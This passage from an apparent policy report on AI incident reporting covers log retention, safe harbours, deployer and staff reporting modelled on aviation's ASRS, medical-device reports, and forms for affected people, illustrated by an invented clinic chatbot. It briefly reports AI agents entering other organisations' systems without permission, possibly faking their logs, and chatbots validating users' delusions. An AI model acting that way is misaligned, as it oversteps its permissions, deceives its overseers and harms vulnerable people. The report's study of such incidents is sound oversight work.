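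An obvious objection to keeping logs is that they contain people's conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover identities from anonymised data. For a product in public use, a scheme could require the developer to keep full logs for a short period, perhaps 90 days, and to preserve the relevant part as soon as anyone suspects an incident. Logs from internal tests contain few outsiders' conversations, so the developer can keep them for years with little risk to anyone's privacy.

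GovAI also proposes more reliable attribution of agents, so that the owner of a system under attack can find out whose agent is responsible. Hugging Face did not know for days. An identifying label would help most with agents that enter a system by accident. An agent that fakes its logs might also remove its label, so the developer should also keep its own list of every outside address its agents contact and compare it with any intrusion that another company discloses.

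### Protecting a developer that reports

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests safe harbours, rules that protect a company from legal liability arising from taking part in reporting. GovAI proposes piloting them to encourage early and candid reports. The Code's sentence about wrongdoing is a weaker form of the same idea, since it governs how a report is interpreted but gives no immunity.

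A safe harbour might protect a careless company at the expense of the people it harmed, so it should cover only the initial report and not the incident itself. Nobody could use the text of that report as evidence against the company in court, but the logs, contracts and victims' testimony would remain available. The company should lose this protection if it reports late, destroys logs or knowingly files something false. It would still be hard to draft a rule that stops plaintiffs from using a report to decide which logs to demand.

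Australia's review recommends prompt notification and a possible new criminal offence, but these conflict. If a notice could lead to prosecution, lawyers will want to approve every word before the company sends it, and the government will get a late, cautiously worded account. Parliament could reduce this problem by treating a prompt report as a reason for leniency.

In aviation, legal protection goes mainly to individual staff, who could lose their jobs and licences. A developer has lawyers and a communications department, so a scheme can reasonably expect more from it in return for protection.

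### Two versions of the account

Full accounts of a breach can contain customers' data, trade secrets and enough detail to help another attacker. Developers will ask the regulator to keep these accounts confidential, and sometimes they will be right to ask.

Complete secrecy, however, can leave outsiders unsure which incident a company reported. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report but did not say when it arrived. Two journalists following the story closely disagreed about which event it covered. Hennis understood it to concern the takeover of a German wiki, whereas Henning reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach but had not reported the German website. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk have no public version either.

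A scheme should therefore ask for two versions and set the contents of the public one in advance. In the invented clinic example, it might read:

> From 26 February to 4 March, a patient chatbot told people who had missed a tablet to take two together. It sent or tried to send this advice 443 times at three clinic groups. Staff and filters stopped 31 messages, and 412 patients received one. Nine followed the advice, and two needed hospital treatment. The company has withdrawn the update. The regulator has removed one passage, on how the filter works, for security reasons.

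The last sentence is there so that readers know what is missing and why. The scheme's staff should decide what to remove after hearing the developer's reasons, and review each removed passage after a year. A company that can withhold the number of people harmed is barely taking part in a reporting scheme, even if it objects that publishing the counts could damage its business.

### Independent investigation

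GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* earlier called for a standing agency with an independent board to find root causes and recommend safety measures. Neither the EU nor California has such an agency. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits of leading developers, but its replacement, SB 53, dropped that requirement.

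Few people outside the large AI companies can interpret the logs of a thousand agents, and many of those who can have worked for one of the companies or hope to. An agency would need years and a lot of money to build a staff. It could not investigate every escape, so it would need a threshold for choosing cases. A reasonable one would be any event in which an agent entered another organisation's systems without permission or someone died.

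Until such an agency exists, a regulator can set minimum terms for the investigations that companies commission themselves. Investigators should be free to choose the period they examine, to ask what the company knew and when, and to publish without its approval, with only the redactions the regulator allows. METR and Redwood had to give up the first two of these freedoms to get access.

GovAI's last proposal is for developers to plan how they will fix a failure, with follow-up to make sure they do it and a way to share the lessons across the industry. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed voluntarily to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but how they use the agreement is unclear. A regulator therefore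 shouldn't assume that one company's lessons have reached the others. It can put the correction in the public version of the report and ask every other developer to say by a set date whether its own systems have the same fault.

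## When deployers report

A deployer usually hears about harm before the developer does. In the invented clinic example, the practice nurse learned from a phone call that a patient had collapsed, but she could not have seen on her screen that the software company had updated the chatbot five days earlier.

The clinic group that employs her may prefer not to report. The patient's family could sue it for putting an unsupervised chatbot on its website. Its contract with the software company may restrict what it says about the product, and replacing a chatbot that also books appointments would be slow and expensive. The nurse has less to lose from a dispute with the supplier, but she might worry that her manager will blame her. Front-line staff are usually the first to notice a problem, so a scheme that accepts reports only from organisations will receive their reports only if a manager agrees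 to pass them on.

### What EU law will require

The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the AI Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and, "without undue delay", tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. A deployer that can't reach the provider takes on the provider's reporting duty and deadlines.

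These duties are among the rules postponed until December 2027 or August 2028, so no clinic has them yet. Even then, police forces won't have to hand over sensitive operational data. Deployers will also have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control, and a clinic whose chatbot runs on the software company's servers may not control any.

The Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna advises firms to decide in advance who assesses an event, who contacts the provider, who preserves the logs and who can order staff to stop using the system. A clinic would need only one page of names and phone numbers for this.

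### How a report loses its account

Telling the provider first is sensible, because only the provider can correct the chatbot for everyone. But the account may then reach the authority through the company with the most reason to shorten it. Suppose the nurse tells her manager, who emails the software company that a patient was "unwell after chatbot advice". The support desk logs this as "output quality, medicines", and the company tells the authority that it has corrected an error in dosage guidance. Nobody has lied, but the authority can't tell that the chatbot contradicted the clinic's leaflet, or that a patient collapsed after following it.

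The same chain can also produce several reports of one fault. Two of the clinic groups had a patient in hospital, so if both groups and the software company notified the authority, it would hold three notices about one fault. According to CSET, the AI Incident Database, which collects press coverage, had 2,813 reports on 547 incidents in September 2023, about five per incident. Its editors can match articles that name the same company and event, but clinic staff describe a shared fault without knowing that anyone else has seen it.

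### How aviation collects reports from staff

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The same could easily happen with three clinic groups that use the same chatbot, if one found a fault and warned only its own staff.

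The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by paying NASA to run a reporting system. NASA had no role in punishing pilots or investigating crashes. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilots' union had told the FAA, "you cannot be the recipient of the information". The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others voluntarily submit reports to it.

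NASA's *ASRS General Report Form* (2009) has fixed fields for facts such as the estimated distance by which two aircraft missed each other and whether the pilot took evasive action. A large space for the account follows, with prompts on how the problem arose, how it was discovered and what people did about it. NASA also asks what the reporter believes "really caused the problem". That question suits a pilot, who understands the cockpit and made some of the decisions herself, better than it would suit a nurse reporting on a chatbot.

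According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff then process each report as follows:

1. Two analysts, drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read it within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix it.
2. They combine reports about the same event into one record.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify a point.
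4. Staff remove anything that could identify the reporter. They return the top strip of the form, which carries her name and the date, as proof that she filed.
5. After a check of the coding, the record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The returned strip matters because prompt reporters get limited protection. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent, she can prove she reported it within 10 days, and she had no violation on record in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal incompetence get no protection. FAA's *Business Rules* adds that NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities that investigate them instead of processing them.

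An AI scheme can copy aviation's independent recipient, proof of filing and partial immunity for staff. It shouldn't turn away reports of actual harm, because AI has no equivalent of the accident investigators who receive them in aviation. It also shouldn't destroy the original accounts, since someone may need to reread them if the cause emerges weeks later. Scheme staff can store the reporter's contact details separately and delete them when the record closes.

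Hiding the clinic's identity from the developer is harder. The nurse has copied out the chatbot's exact words, so the developer can search its logs for them and find the clinic. Removing her name still protects her in a large practice, but perhaps not in one with a single nurse. The public version could give only the month and year of each event, which is all the aviation database stores, according to the FAA's *Data Dictionary*.

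In September 2025 NASA estimated that it would receive 126,000 ASRS reports a year, each taking the reporter about 30 minutes. Processing them costs roughly $3 million, or about $24 a report. Some 107,100, or 85 per cent, arrive through airlines' own reporting systems, which spares staff from reporting twice. The airlines pass on only "select data fields", so an AI scheme that imported hospital reports this way should require the whole account. Fewer than 20 per cent of ASRS reports enter the database, but NASA (2017) lists types of event that analysts always code in full, including near collisions in the air and loss of control.

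The FAA warns that ASRS data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Some aviation staff have never heard of the system, and some groups are more willing to report than others. NASA doesn't verify the reports, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from flight recorder data. The yearly number of reports fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic had sharply reduced air traffic, so the drop isn't evidence that flying became safer.

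The reports are much better at finding hazards, because one good report can be enough to reveal a hazard. In 2023 an alert led an FAA office to find that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, about one for every 280.

### Reports on medical devices that use AI

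The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already receives reports on some AI systems because they are medical devices. Its public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), holds reports from manufacturers, hospitals and voluntary reporters such as doctors and patients.

Babic and colleagues, in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the reports on about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. StarFish Medical, a device consultancy, notes that most of those reports were about only two devices. Its own searches also found very few AI devices with any entry in MAUDE.

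The missing entries don't mean that the other devices work well. StarFish gives the example of an imaging device that should detect cancer with 85 per cent sensitivity, which means it will miss 15 of every 100 cancers even when it works as advertised. A radiologist who discovers one missed cancer can't tell whether the device misses 15 in every 100 or 30, so she has no obvious malfunction to report. The hospital could find out by comparing a year's scans with later diagnoses, but a form for reporting single events wouldn't prompt it to do so.

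The TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations, has been the subject of many reports, but their meaning is unclear. According to Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about the first three years of the device's use. In 2021 the manufacturer announced that it had added machine-learning software. The FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

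That is a rise from fewer than three reports a year to about 25. The published figures don't include the number of operations, and the rate per operation would not have changed if surgeons used the device nine times as often after the update. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* cautions that FDA device reports may be incomplete and aren't intended to establish causes. Two stroke victims have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Reuters could not verify the allegation. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the device, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

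Integra has a point about what a hospital can prove, but its reply is not evidence that the software was safe. To find out whether it was, an investigator would need the surgeon's account, the software's log of that operation and the number of operations before and after the update.

### One number from the nurse to the developer

A deployer's report should therefore be in several parts, each filled in by whoever knows the answers.

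| Who answers | What they report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse or receptionist | What the chatbot wrote, what the patient did, whether anyone needed treatment, who stepped in | The same day |
| Practice manager | How many patients followed the advice and what happened to them | Within two weeks |
| Software company | Version, dates, messages generated, suspected cause | Within two weeks, then a final report |
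| Clinic group | Total conversations, and how many concerned medicines | Once a year |

The nurse had to answer "unknown" to five questions on the filled-in clinic form. A staff form should leave these questions to the manager and the company. It need only require the reporter's role, the product, the date and whether anyone needed treatment, and it should accept "don't know" as an answer.

When a clinic employee submits a report, the scheme issues an event number, say 1041, which is also her proof of filing. It forwards her account, without her name, to the software company, the clinic group and the authority under that number. The company adds its technical answers to 1041 instead of opening a new report, and it can't edit her words. Her manager can add a correction but can't hold the report back. Every later email, support ticket or legal notice must include 1041, so an authority that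 hears from both the clinic and the company still counts one event.

Waiting a fortnight for permission to send a correct report does more harm than reading and closing a mistaken one. Some managers will object that a nurse may have misunderstood the transcript and that they could have saved everyone the trouble, and sometimes they will be right.

The scheme can use the clinic group's yearly figure on use to notice when reports may be missing. If a group held 90,000 conversations and filed no reports all year, its staff may not know that the scheme exists. For a fault that lasted only a week, the rate still has to come from the company's logs, because the yearly figure doesn't show how many conversations took place that week.

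### Three reports, one fault

The shared number can't reveal on its own that several clinics have the same fault. All the details below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Practice nurse | Receptionist | Nurse who checks replies |
| Filed | 3 March | 3 March | 4 March |
| Number at first | 1041 | 1046 | 1052 |
| Main line of the account | "The chatbot told her to take two tablets together to catch up." | "Diabetic patient took too many tablets. Says it was on our website." | "Held back a reply because it doesn't match our leaflet." |
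| Wrong messages | 150 | 180 | 113 |
| Stopped | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Patients who received one | 142 | 166 | 104 |
| Patients who followed it | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Patients in hospital | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number after merging | 1041-A | 1041-B | 1041-C |

A search for "chatbot" would find only the first of these lines, and a search for "tablets" would miss the third. Based only on these words, the scheme would probably log three separate faults: a dosing error, a patient's mistake and an out-of-date leaflet.

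The nurse in Group A had attached the transcript, so the software company can search its logs for the wrong sentence. It finds the sentence at all three groups, in version 4.2, from 26 February, and enters 1041 as the common fault on the other two reports. Withdrawing the update stopped the wrong answer everywhere, so the scheme's staff merge the records into one fault with three deployments. The old numbers still lead to the merged record, so the receptionist can look up 1046 and learn that the patient had not misread the website.

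If Group C had reported nothing, the company's search would still have found 113 wrong messages there. The scheme could then have told Group C to phone the 104 patients who had received one.

The company could lower its total by claiming that unrelated reports share a cause, so the scheme's staff should ask for the log entries behind each proposed merger. If Group C's chatbot kept giving the wrong answer after the company withdrew the update there, staff should count report 1052 as a separate fault again.

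## When affected people report

Many people harmed by AI systems never chose to use them, unlike the 412 patients in the invented clinic example, who received the wrong medicine advice after typing a question into the chatbot. They include a job applicant whom software ranks near the bottom and a mother whose son stops taking his medicine because of a chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues argue that developers and deployers may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, and that only reports from the people affected will reveal them.

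### What non-users can't know

| Who reports | What they can describe | What they may not know | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected job applicant | Her application and the refusal | That a model ranked her, or how it ranked people like her | The employer |
| Cyclist hit by a delivery robot | The collision and the logo on the robot | Whether software or a remote operator was steering | The delivery company |
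| Parent of a chatbot user | How her son has changed | What the chatbot wrote, unless he shows her | Her son, or the developer |
| Victim of a phone scam | The voice, the story and the money she sent | Whether software imitated her grandson's voice | Possibly nobody |
| Company whose systems an agent entered | The intrusion and its date | Whose agent it was, and which other companies it entered | The developer |

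All five can describe the harm better than they can describe the AI's role in it. A scheme that requires reporters to show that an AI system was involved will therefore exclude most of them.

The FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about $40,000 each, according to Alaska Native News' *Cryptocurrency and AI Scams Bilk Americans of Billions*. Scammers used cloned voices, fake profiles and convincing videos of relatives or public figures, so most of the reports come from people who weren't using the AI themselves. The total may be too low, because victims who never suspect that a voice was synthetic file ordinary fraud complaints, or too high, because those who have read about cloned voices may mistake a good human mimic for software.

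Organisations can also be unaware that an AI system has affected them. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The models read public information, and a website's owner would have trouble telling such a visit from any other. GovAI's proposal to make agents traceable would help, and the name of an agent's owner needn't be public. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that only authorised parties might see it. A reporting scheme could take the agent's identifier from the victim and look up the owner itself, but only if most developers adopted the same system.

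### Why a customer complaints desk fails them

In March 2025 a woman in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Her son was having a delusional breakdown, and she said that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She couldn't find a contact number for OpenAI, and she had no account or order with the company for a complaints desk to start from.

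It would also have included the question "How satisfied were you with our service?", which neither a parent in her position nor a cyclist with a broken wrist could sensibly answer.

The desk also sends the report to the party the complaint is about. This can work well for customers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards complaints to banks, lenders and credit reporting agencies, which should normally reply within 15 days. According to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the bureau forwarded about 6 million complaints in 2025, and companies answered 99.6 per cent of them on time. In 37 per cent of cases, companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record.

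A company can send a complaint back if it can't confirm a commercial relationship with the person named. The rule protects customers' information from strangers, and in banking it probably excludes few genuine complaints. An AI developer could use the same rule to return nearly every report from a non-user. An AI scheme should therefore take reports directly and decide who needs a copy. It should ask reporters before passing on their names, because a rejected job applicant, for example, may want to apply to the same employer again.

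### What volunteered accounts have revealed

The Utah complaint became public because journalists asked for it. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* draws on a freedom of information request for complaints about ChatGPT made to the FTC in the year up to the summer of 2025. There were 93 complaints, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide.

Some complainants couldn't cancel a subscription or had fallen for a fake ChatGPT site. Others had followed bad instructions, and as a result a puppy fell ill and somebody burned their skin while cleaning a washing machine. The mental health complaints were the most alarming. A user in Virginia, in their early sixties, had come to believe after weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that somebody meant to kill them, and had stayed awake for more than 24 hours. A user in Washington state asked whether they were hallucinating, and ChatGPT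 told them they weren't. The FTC had removed identifying details, so Gizmodo could not verify any of this.

FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a wider set of about 200 complaints against AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Many concern usage limits, lost access and unanswered emails to customer support. Several people who complained about xAI had actually dealt with cryptocurrency services they had confused with it.

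Both collections omit anyone who couldn't name a product or company, because the journalists searched by name. A rejected applicant who complained about an unfair employer wouldn't appear in either. The FTC uses complaints to decide where to investigate and doesn't answer each one. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies over risks to consumers. Keith notes that it gave no details, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether the complaints played any part.

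The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected more accounts than the FTC did, and faster. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed the 237 responses submitted through a form on the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. They excluded 52 that were empty, duplicated or too vague, which left 95 accounts by users and 90 by relatives, partners and others close to a user. The group therefore received 185 usable accounts in six months, all about mental health, while the FTC received 93 on all subjects in a year. The comparison is loose because the group's form was open later and covered other chatbots and other countries, but it suggests that the number of accounts depends heavily on whether people know of an organisation that wants them.

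Clinicians judged that 102 of the 185 accounts described delusional beliefs, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Morrin and colleagues describe this only as early detection of a danger signal. The accounts came from people who wanted to report harm, so the 55 per cent that described delusional beliefs does not show how often chatbot users become delusional.

Relatives and friends mentioned isolation more often than users did, by 54 percentage points, and a loss of insight more often, by 38 points. People in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, which would make relatives the better witnesses, but relatives may also write only when things have become very bad. The accounts don't show which explanation matters more, so a scheme should count the two kinds of reporter separately. It needs both, because all four accounts that described a suicide came from someone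 other than the user.

### A form that begins with the account

A form for clinic staff can begin with the reporter's role, the system and the date. But an affected person who sees "Name of AI system" at the top of the page may conclude that the form isn't for her. Her form should begin with a large box for her account, followed by a few questions that each accept "not sure" as an answer.

The Human Line Project's form for relatives helpfully offered "Not sure" or "I don't know" on two of the questions relatives would find hardest, whether the person had said the AI was alive and whether the person had withdrawn from others. But it also asked "What is your gender?", although the relative was reporting about someone else. Of the 80 people whose gender the study could report, 74 appear in relatives' accounts, so some of the recorded genders may be the relatives' own.

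Another of its questions listed 14 types of harm, including psychosis and delusions, which most parents can't diagnose. Even the clinicians who read the accounts in pairs agreed only 71 per cent of the time on whether delusions were present, and a third clinician had to settle the rest. As with severity grades, the form should ask what people saw and leave trained staff to choose the category.

Here is how a patient in Group C of the invented clinic example might fill in a short form on 6 March, before her surgery has phoned her:

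> I missed my water tablet on the Friday. On Saturday morning I asked the help box on the surgery website what to do and it said take two together. I was dizzy all day and didn't go to my sister's. I thought I'd caught something. Then my neighbour had a call from her surgery telling her not to do it, so I wondered. I don't know if it's a person or a machine that answers.

| Question | Patient's answer | What staff add |
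|---|---|---|
| Did this happen to you or someone else? | To me | First-hand account |
| When? | 28 February | Within the dates of fault 1041 |
| Was a computer system or AI involved? | Not sure | Yes, chatbot version 4.2, from the company's log |
| Did anyone need medical treatment? | No | Ill at home for a day, untreated |
| Has this happened to anyone else? | Not sure, maybe my neighbour | Neighbour's clinic is in Group A |
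| How can we reach you? | By phone | Stored separately from the account |

Staff attach her report to record 1041-C. The clinics' forms cover only hospital treatment, so without her account the record would omit the lost day in bed. She also connects two clinic groups, a link neither group could have made from its own phone calls.

The form should stay this short even if researchers would like more. It also has to work for teenagers, since 12 of the first-hand accounts in the study by Morrin and colleagues concerned people under 18, compared with one of the accounts written by others.

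### Consent to publish

In 2015 the CFPB began publishing complainants' written accounts, which it calls narratives, in its public database. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Bureau publishes thousands of consumer complaint narratives* reported that, under the original terms, complainants had to opt in and the bureau removed personal information before publication. On 14 August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing the narratives, saying that they were unverified, gave only one side and confused readers. Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026) quotes the bureau's description of them as a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences".

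The description is fair, but it applies equally to the numbers, which come from the same self-selected people. *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives*, a newsletter from the data vendor Cobalt Intelligence, lists fifteen fixed fields that remain for each complaint, including the company, the product and the issue. A reader can still see that a lender drew 500 complaints about fees but can no longer read what the borrowers said had happened, and those accounts were the best protection against misreading the count.

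There is some evidence that publishing complaints changes what companies do. The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) argues that companies fix problems because complaints are public, and points to nearly six million people who have received some kind of relief. That figure doesn't show that publication led to the relief, since the bureau sends companies complaints for a response whether or not it publishes the narrative. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang et al., 2026) cites research in which public disclosure disciplines banks because depositors react to it. The effect may be weaker for AI, because the injured person often isn't the customer. A rejected job applicant, for example, didn't buy the hiring software. The employers who buy it might read the accounts, though, and publication could matter to them.

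An AI scheme should publish accounts, but only with consent that it asks for separately. It should ask on a separate page after the person has submitted the report, with no box ticked in advance and a plain statement that refusing won't affect how staff handle the report. Three options are enough: publish my words without my name, publish a summary written by staff, or publish nothing. Staff read and count every report, whichever option the person chooses.

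The Virginia complainant wrote after a sleepless night of terror, and people in that state shouldn't have to decide what strangers may read. The scheme can ask for consent again a month later and publish nothing until it has the second answer. It should also tell people that it can't recall a published account. ICBA's *CFPB to stop publishing consumer complaints* (2026) notes that narratives already published remain in the public domain for freedom of information purposes.

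A mother can consent to the publication of her own words but not of details about her son's illness. Unless he agrees, staff should publish only a summary that nobody could trace to him.

### Answering people, and helping those in distress

Several of the complaints Gizmodo published are requests for help as much as reports. The Virginia complainant asked for a human at OpenAI to contact them. A complainant in North Carolina, who believed the company had stolen their ideas, ended by saying how alone they felt. The agency that received these complaints doesn't reply to each one.

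The operators of an AI scheme should expect such messages. The form should show crisis numbers for the reporter's country above the account box and state that nobody monitors reports around the clock. Software can flag accounts that mention suicide, violence or stopping medicine, and a trained person should read those the same day. Giving a phone number or email address should be optional, but the form should explain that nobody can reply without one. Morrin and colleagues received the Human Line Project's accounts with all contact details removed, which protected the writers but prevented the researchers from asking follow-up questions.

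Everyone who files a report should get a reference number at once and a substantive answer within a set time. The CFPB's 15 days is a reasonable model. The answer might be that staff have linked the report to a known fault, that the company found no matching conversation, or that no AI system was involved. A rejected applicant could be learning for the first time that software ranked her. Staff can write one reply for each fault and send it to every reporter in the record, so the work depends more on the number of faults than on the number of reports. Reports that match nothing will need individual replies, and a scheme that lacks the resources to write them promptly should say on the form how long people will wait.

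### False, duplicated and machine-written reports

People abuse a public form once they can gain from it. Complaints to the CFPB rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025, and 88 per cent of the 2025 total concerned credit reporting. The bureau blames misuse by credit repair businesses, among others, for the increase. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud, 302,200 as duplicates and 63,200 as submitted by an unauthorised third party.

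A single credit reporting agency accounted for more than 90 per cent of the fraud returns. The totals don't show whether it was the main target or uses the label more freely than its competitors. In an AI scheme, the company should be able to say that a report looks false, but the scheme's staff have to decide whether it is.

In February 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made complaints harder to file by adding warning notices and statements that people must accept first. Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026) called these additions "onerous and legally dubious". They might well deter someone with a genuine but uncertain case, but they won't stop software that files complaints in bulk.

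*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand on a public service to AI. Its method can't show that AI caused the surges, but 87 per cent of the cases fit the same pattern, in which people used language models to generate text cheaply and then submitted it by hand. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Fees, in-person appointments and limits on filing have worked quickly in earlier surges, but they put off poorer people and those less comfortable with computers. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell humans from programs, are no longer reliable.

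Rejecting machine-written text would be worse. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by August 2024 language models had written or substantially altered about 18 per cent of the text in consumer finance complaints. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates, at 19.9 per cent compared with 17.4 per cent elsewhere. If AI harm reports were similar, a perfect detector would flag about 180 of every 1,000, many of them from people who needed help with the writing.

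The complaint from Washington state illustrates the same point. Its closing lines call it "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote at least part of it. But it includes the date, the length of the conversation (57 minutes) and the number of exchanges (71), which would probably be enough for OpenAI to find the conversation and read it. A scheme that rejected the report for its style would lose those details.

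A better approach is to let nearly everything in and be strict about what staff count and publish. These rules would do most of the work:

- Limit the account to about 1,000 words, with room for attachments. Almost no honest reporter needs more, and the limit deals with long machine-written reports, which a cap on the number of reports wouldn't.
- Label each report "unconfirmed", "supported" or "contradicted". A transcript, a rejection letter or a match in the developer's log moves it out of the first group. Publish the three totals separately.
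- Group reports with the same text, but keep a count of the people behind them. A hundred identical paragraphs may come from one person with a program or from a hundred tenants sharing a template.
- Offer a phone line, so that people who struggle with the form have another way in.
- Every quarter, contact a random sample of the people whose reports staff rejected, and publish the share that turned out to be genuine.

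Staff at a busy scheme will want to skip the last rule. Suppose they reject 2,000 reports in a quarter, reach 50 of the people who sent them, and find that five of those reports were genuine. The screening would then be rejecting about 200 genuine reports a quarter, which staff would not have known without the follow-up.

### Asking a sample of everyone

Screening doesn't account for people who never write in. Customer researchers avoided much of this problem by choosing whom to ask, and an AI scheme can do the same with a survey. The scheme picks people at random from everyone who could have been affected, including those with nothing to report. It asks each of them how many good and bad events they had over a fixed period, such as the last three months, and then for one written account. It should ask for an account of the most recent event, because people asked for any event will choose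 the most memorable.

Suppose the three clinic groups have 60,000 patients in total and invite 2,000 at random. If 54 per cent reply, as in Friman's survey of Swedish passengers, 1,080 will answer. If 27 of them say the website gave them an answer they later found to be wrong, that is 2.5 per cent, or about 1,500 of the 60,000. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 940 to 2,060, and the 46 per cent who didn't reply may have had different experiences.

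The survey would almost certainly miss the two hospital cases. With 1,080 replies from 60,000 patients, the chance that either patient replied is under 4 per cent. Volunteered reports are far better at finding rare, severe harm, while the survey is better at finding common, mild harm that nobody bothers to report.

The survey also has to work when people don't know they have been harmed. About seven of the 412 patients who received the wrong advice would reply, and most would sincerely say that nothing had gone wrong. So the survey should ask about ordinary events as well: "Tell us about the last time you asked the website about a medicine. What did it say?" A pharmacist reading the answers would notice the double dose. The survey should also ask whether people told anyone, because comparing their answers with the reports on file helps to estimate how many events the scheme misses.

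It can be hard to find a list for sampling people who never chose the system. Employers know everyone who applied to them, so a regulator could require them to send out the invitations. If 300 of the applicants who reply had been rejected, staff could ask the employers whether software had ranked each one. They could not do this for every rejection in a country. Bystanders and relatives are on no company's list, so a scheme could reach them only through a general sample of households, which would cost more.

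The online survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) is a useful model for wording questions about harm. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional AI tool, with or without a description of how it failed, then answered whether they had encountered anything similar. A harm survey could borrow this method because people can recognise a situation without knowing the term "AI incident". It would have to add a fixed period and a count of events, and show each person several scenarios, because answers about a single scenario can't show how much harm one person has encountered.

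## Turning written accounts into categories

Coding means assigning each account to categories so that accounts can be totalled, and it comes late in the handling of a report. The table traces report 1046 from the invented clinic example, in which a receptionist wrote, "Diabetic patient took too many tablets. Says it was on our website."

| Step | What staff do | Report 1046 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Send the event number and say when an answer will come | The receptionist gets her number at once |
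| Remove personal details | Make a working copy without names or addresses | Staff replace the patient's name with "the patient" |
| Check for duplicates | Search for other reports of the same event, then of the same fault | Nobody else has reported this patient, but another report that week mentions tablets |
| Call back | Ask for missing facts that could change the coding | The patient had typed a question into the help box. He rang on Monday to say what it told him, and a colleague said he must have misread it |
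| Code | Assign categories | "Wrong advice on dose", "Hospital treatment" |
| Flag | Note anything that no category covers | The patient reported the fault correctly, and the clinic didn't believe him |

Staff should remove personal details before a coder or a language model reads the account, but they can easily cut too much. The time of the conversation and the chatbot's exact words have to stay in the working copy, because the software company can't find the conversation in its logs without them.

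If two people describe the same event, staff should count it once and keep both accounts, as the AI Incident Database does. One reason, according to its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), is that people often disagree about what happened.

Calling back is the most expensive step, so staff should call only when an answer could change a code or link the report to a known fault. In this case, a call of a few minutes, like those NASA's analysts make to pilots, revealed that a vague complaint was about a chatbot fault. Staff should add the answer below the original account, with its own date.

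### Writing a codebook

A codebook is the written set of rules that coders follow. Each category needs a definition, a note of what it leaves out, a typical example and a ruling on at least one borderline case. An entry for the clinics might read:

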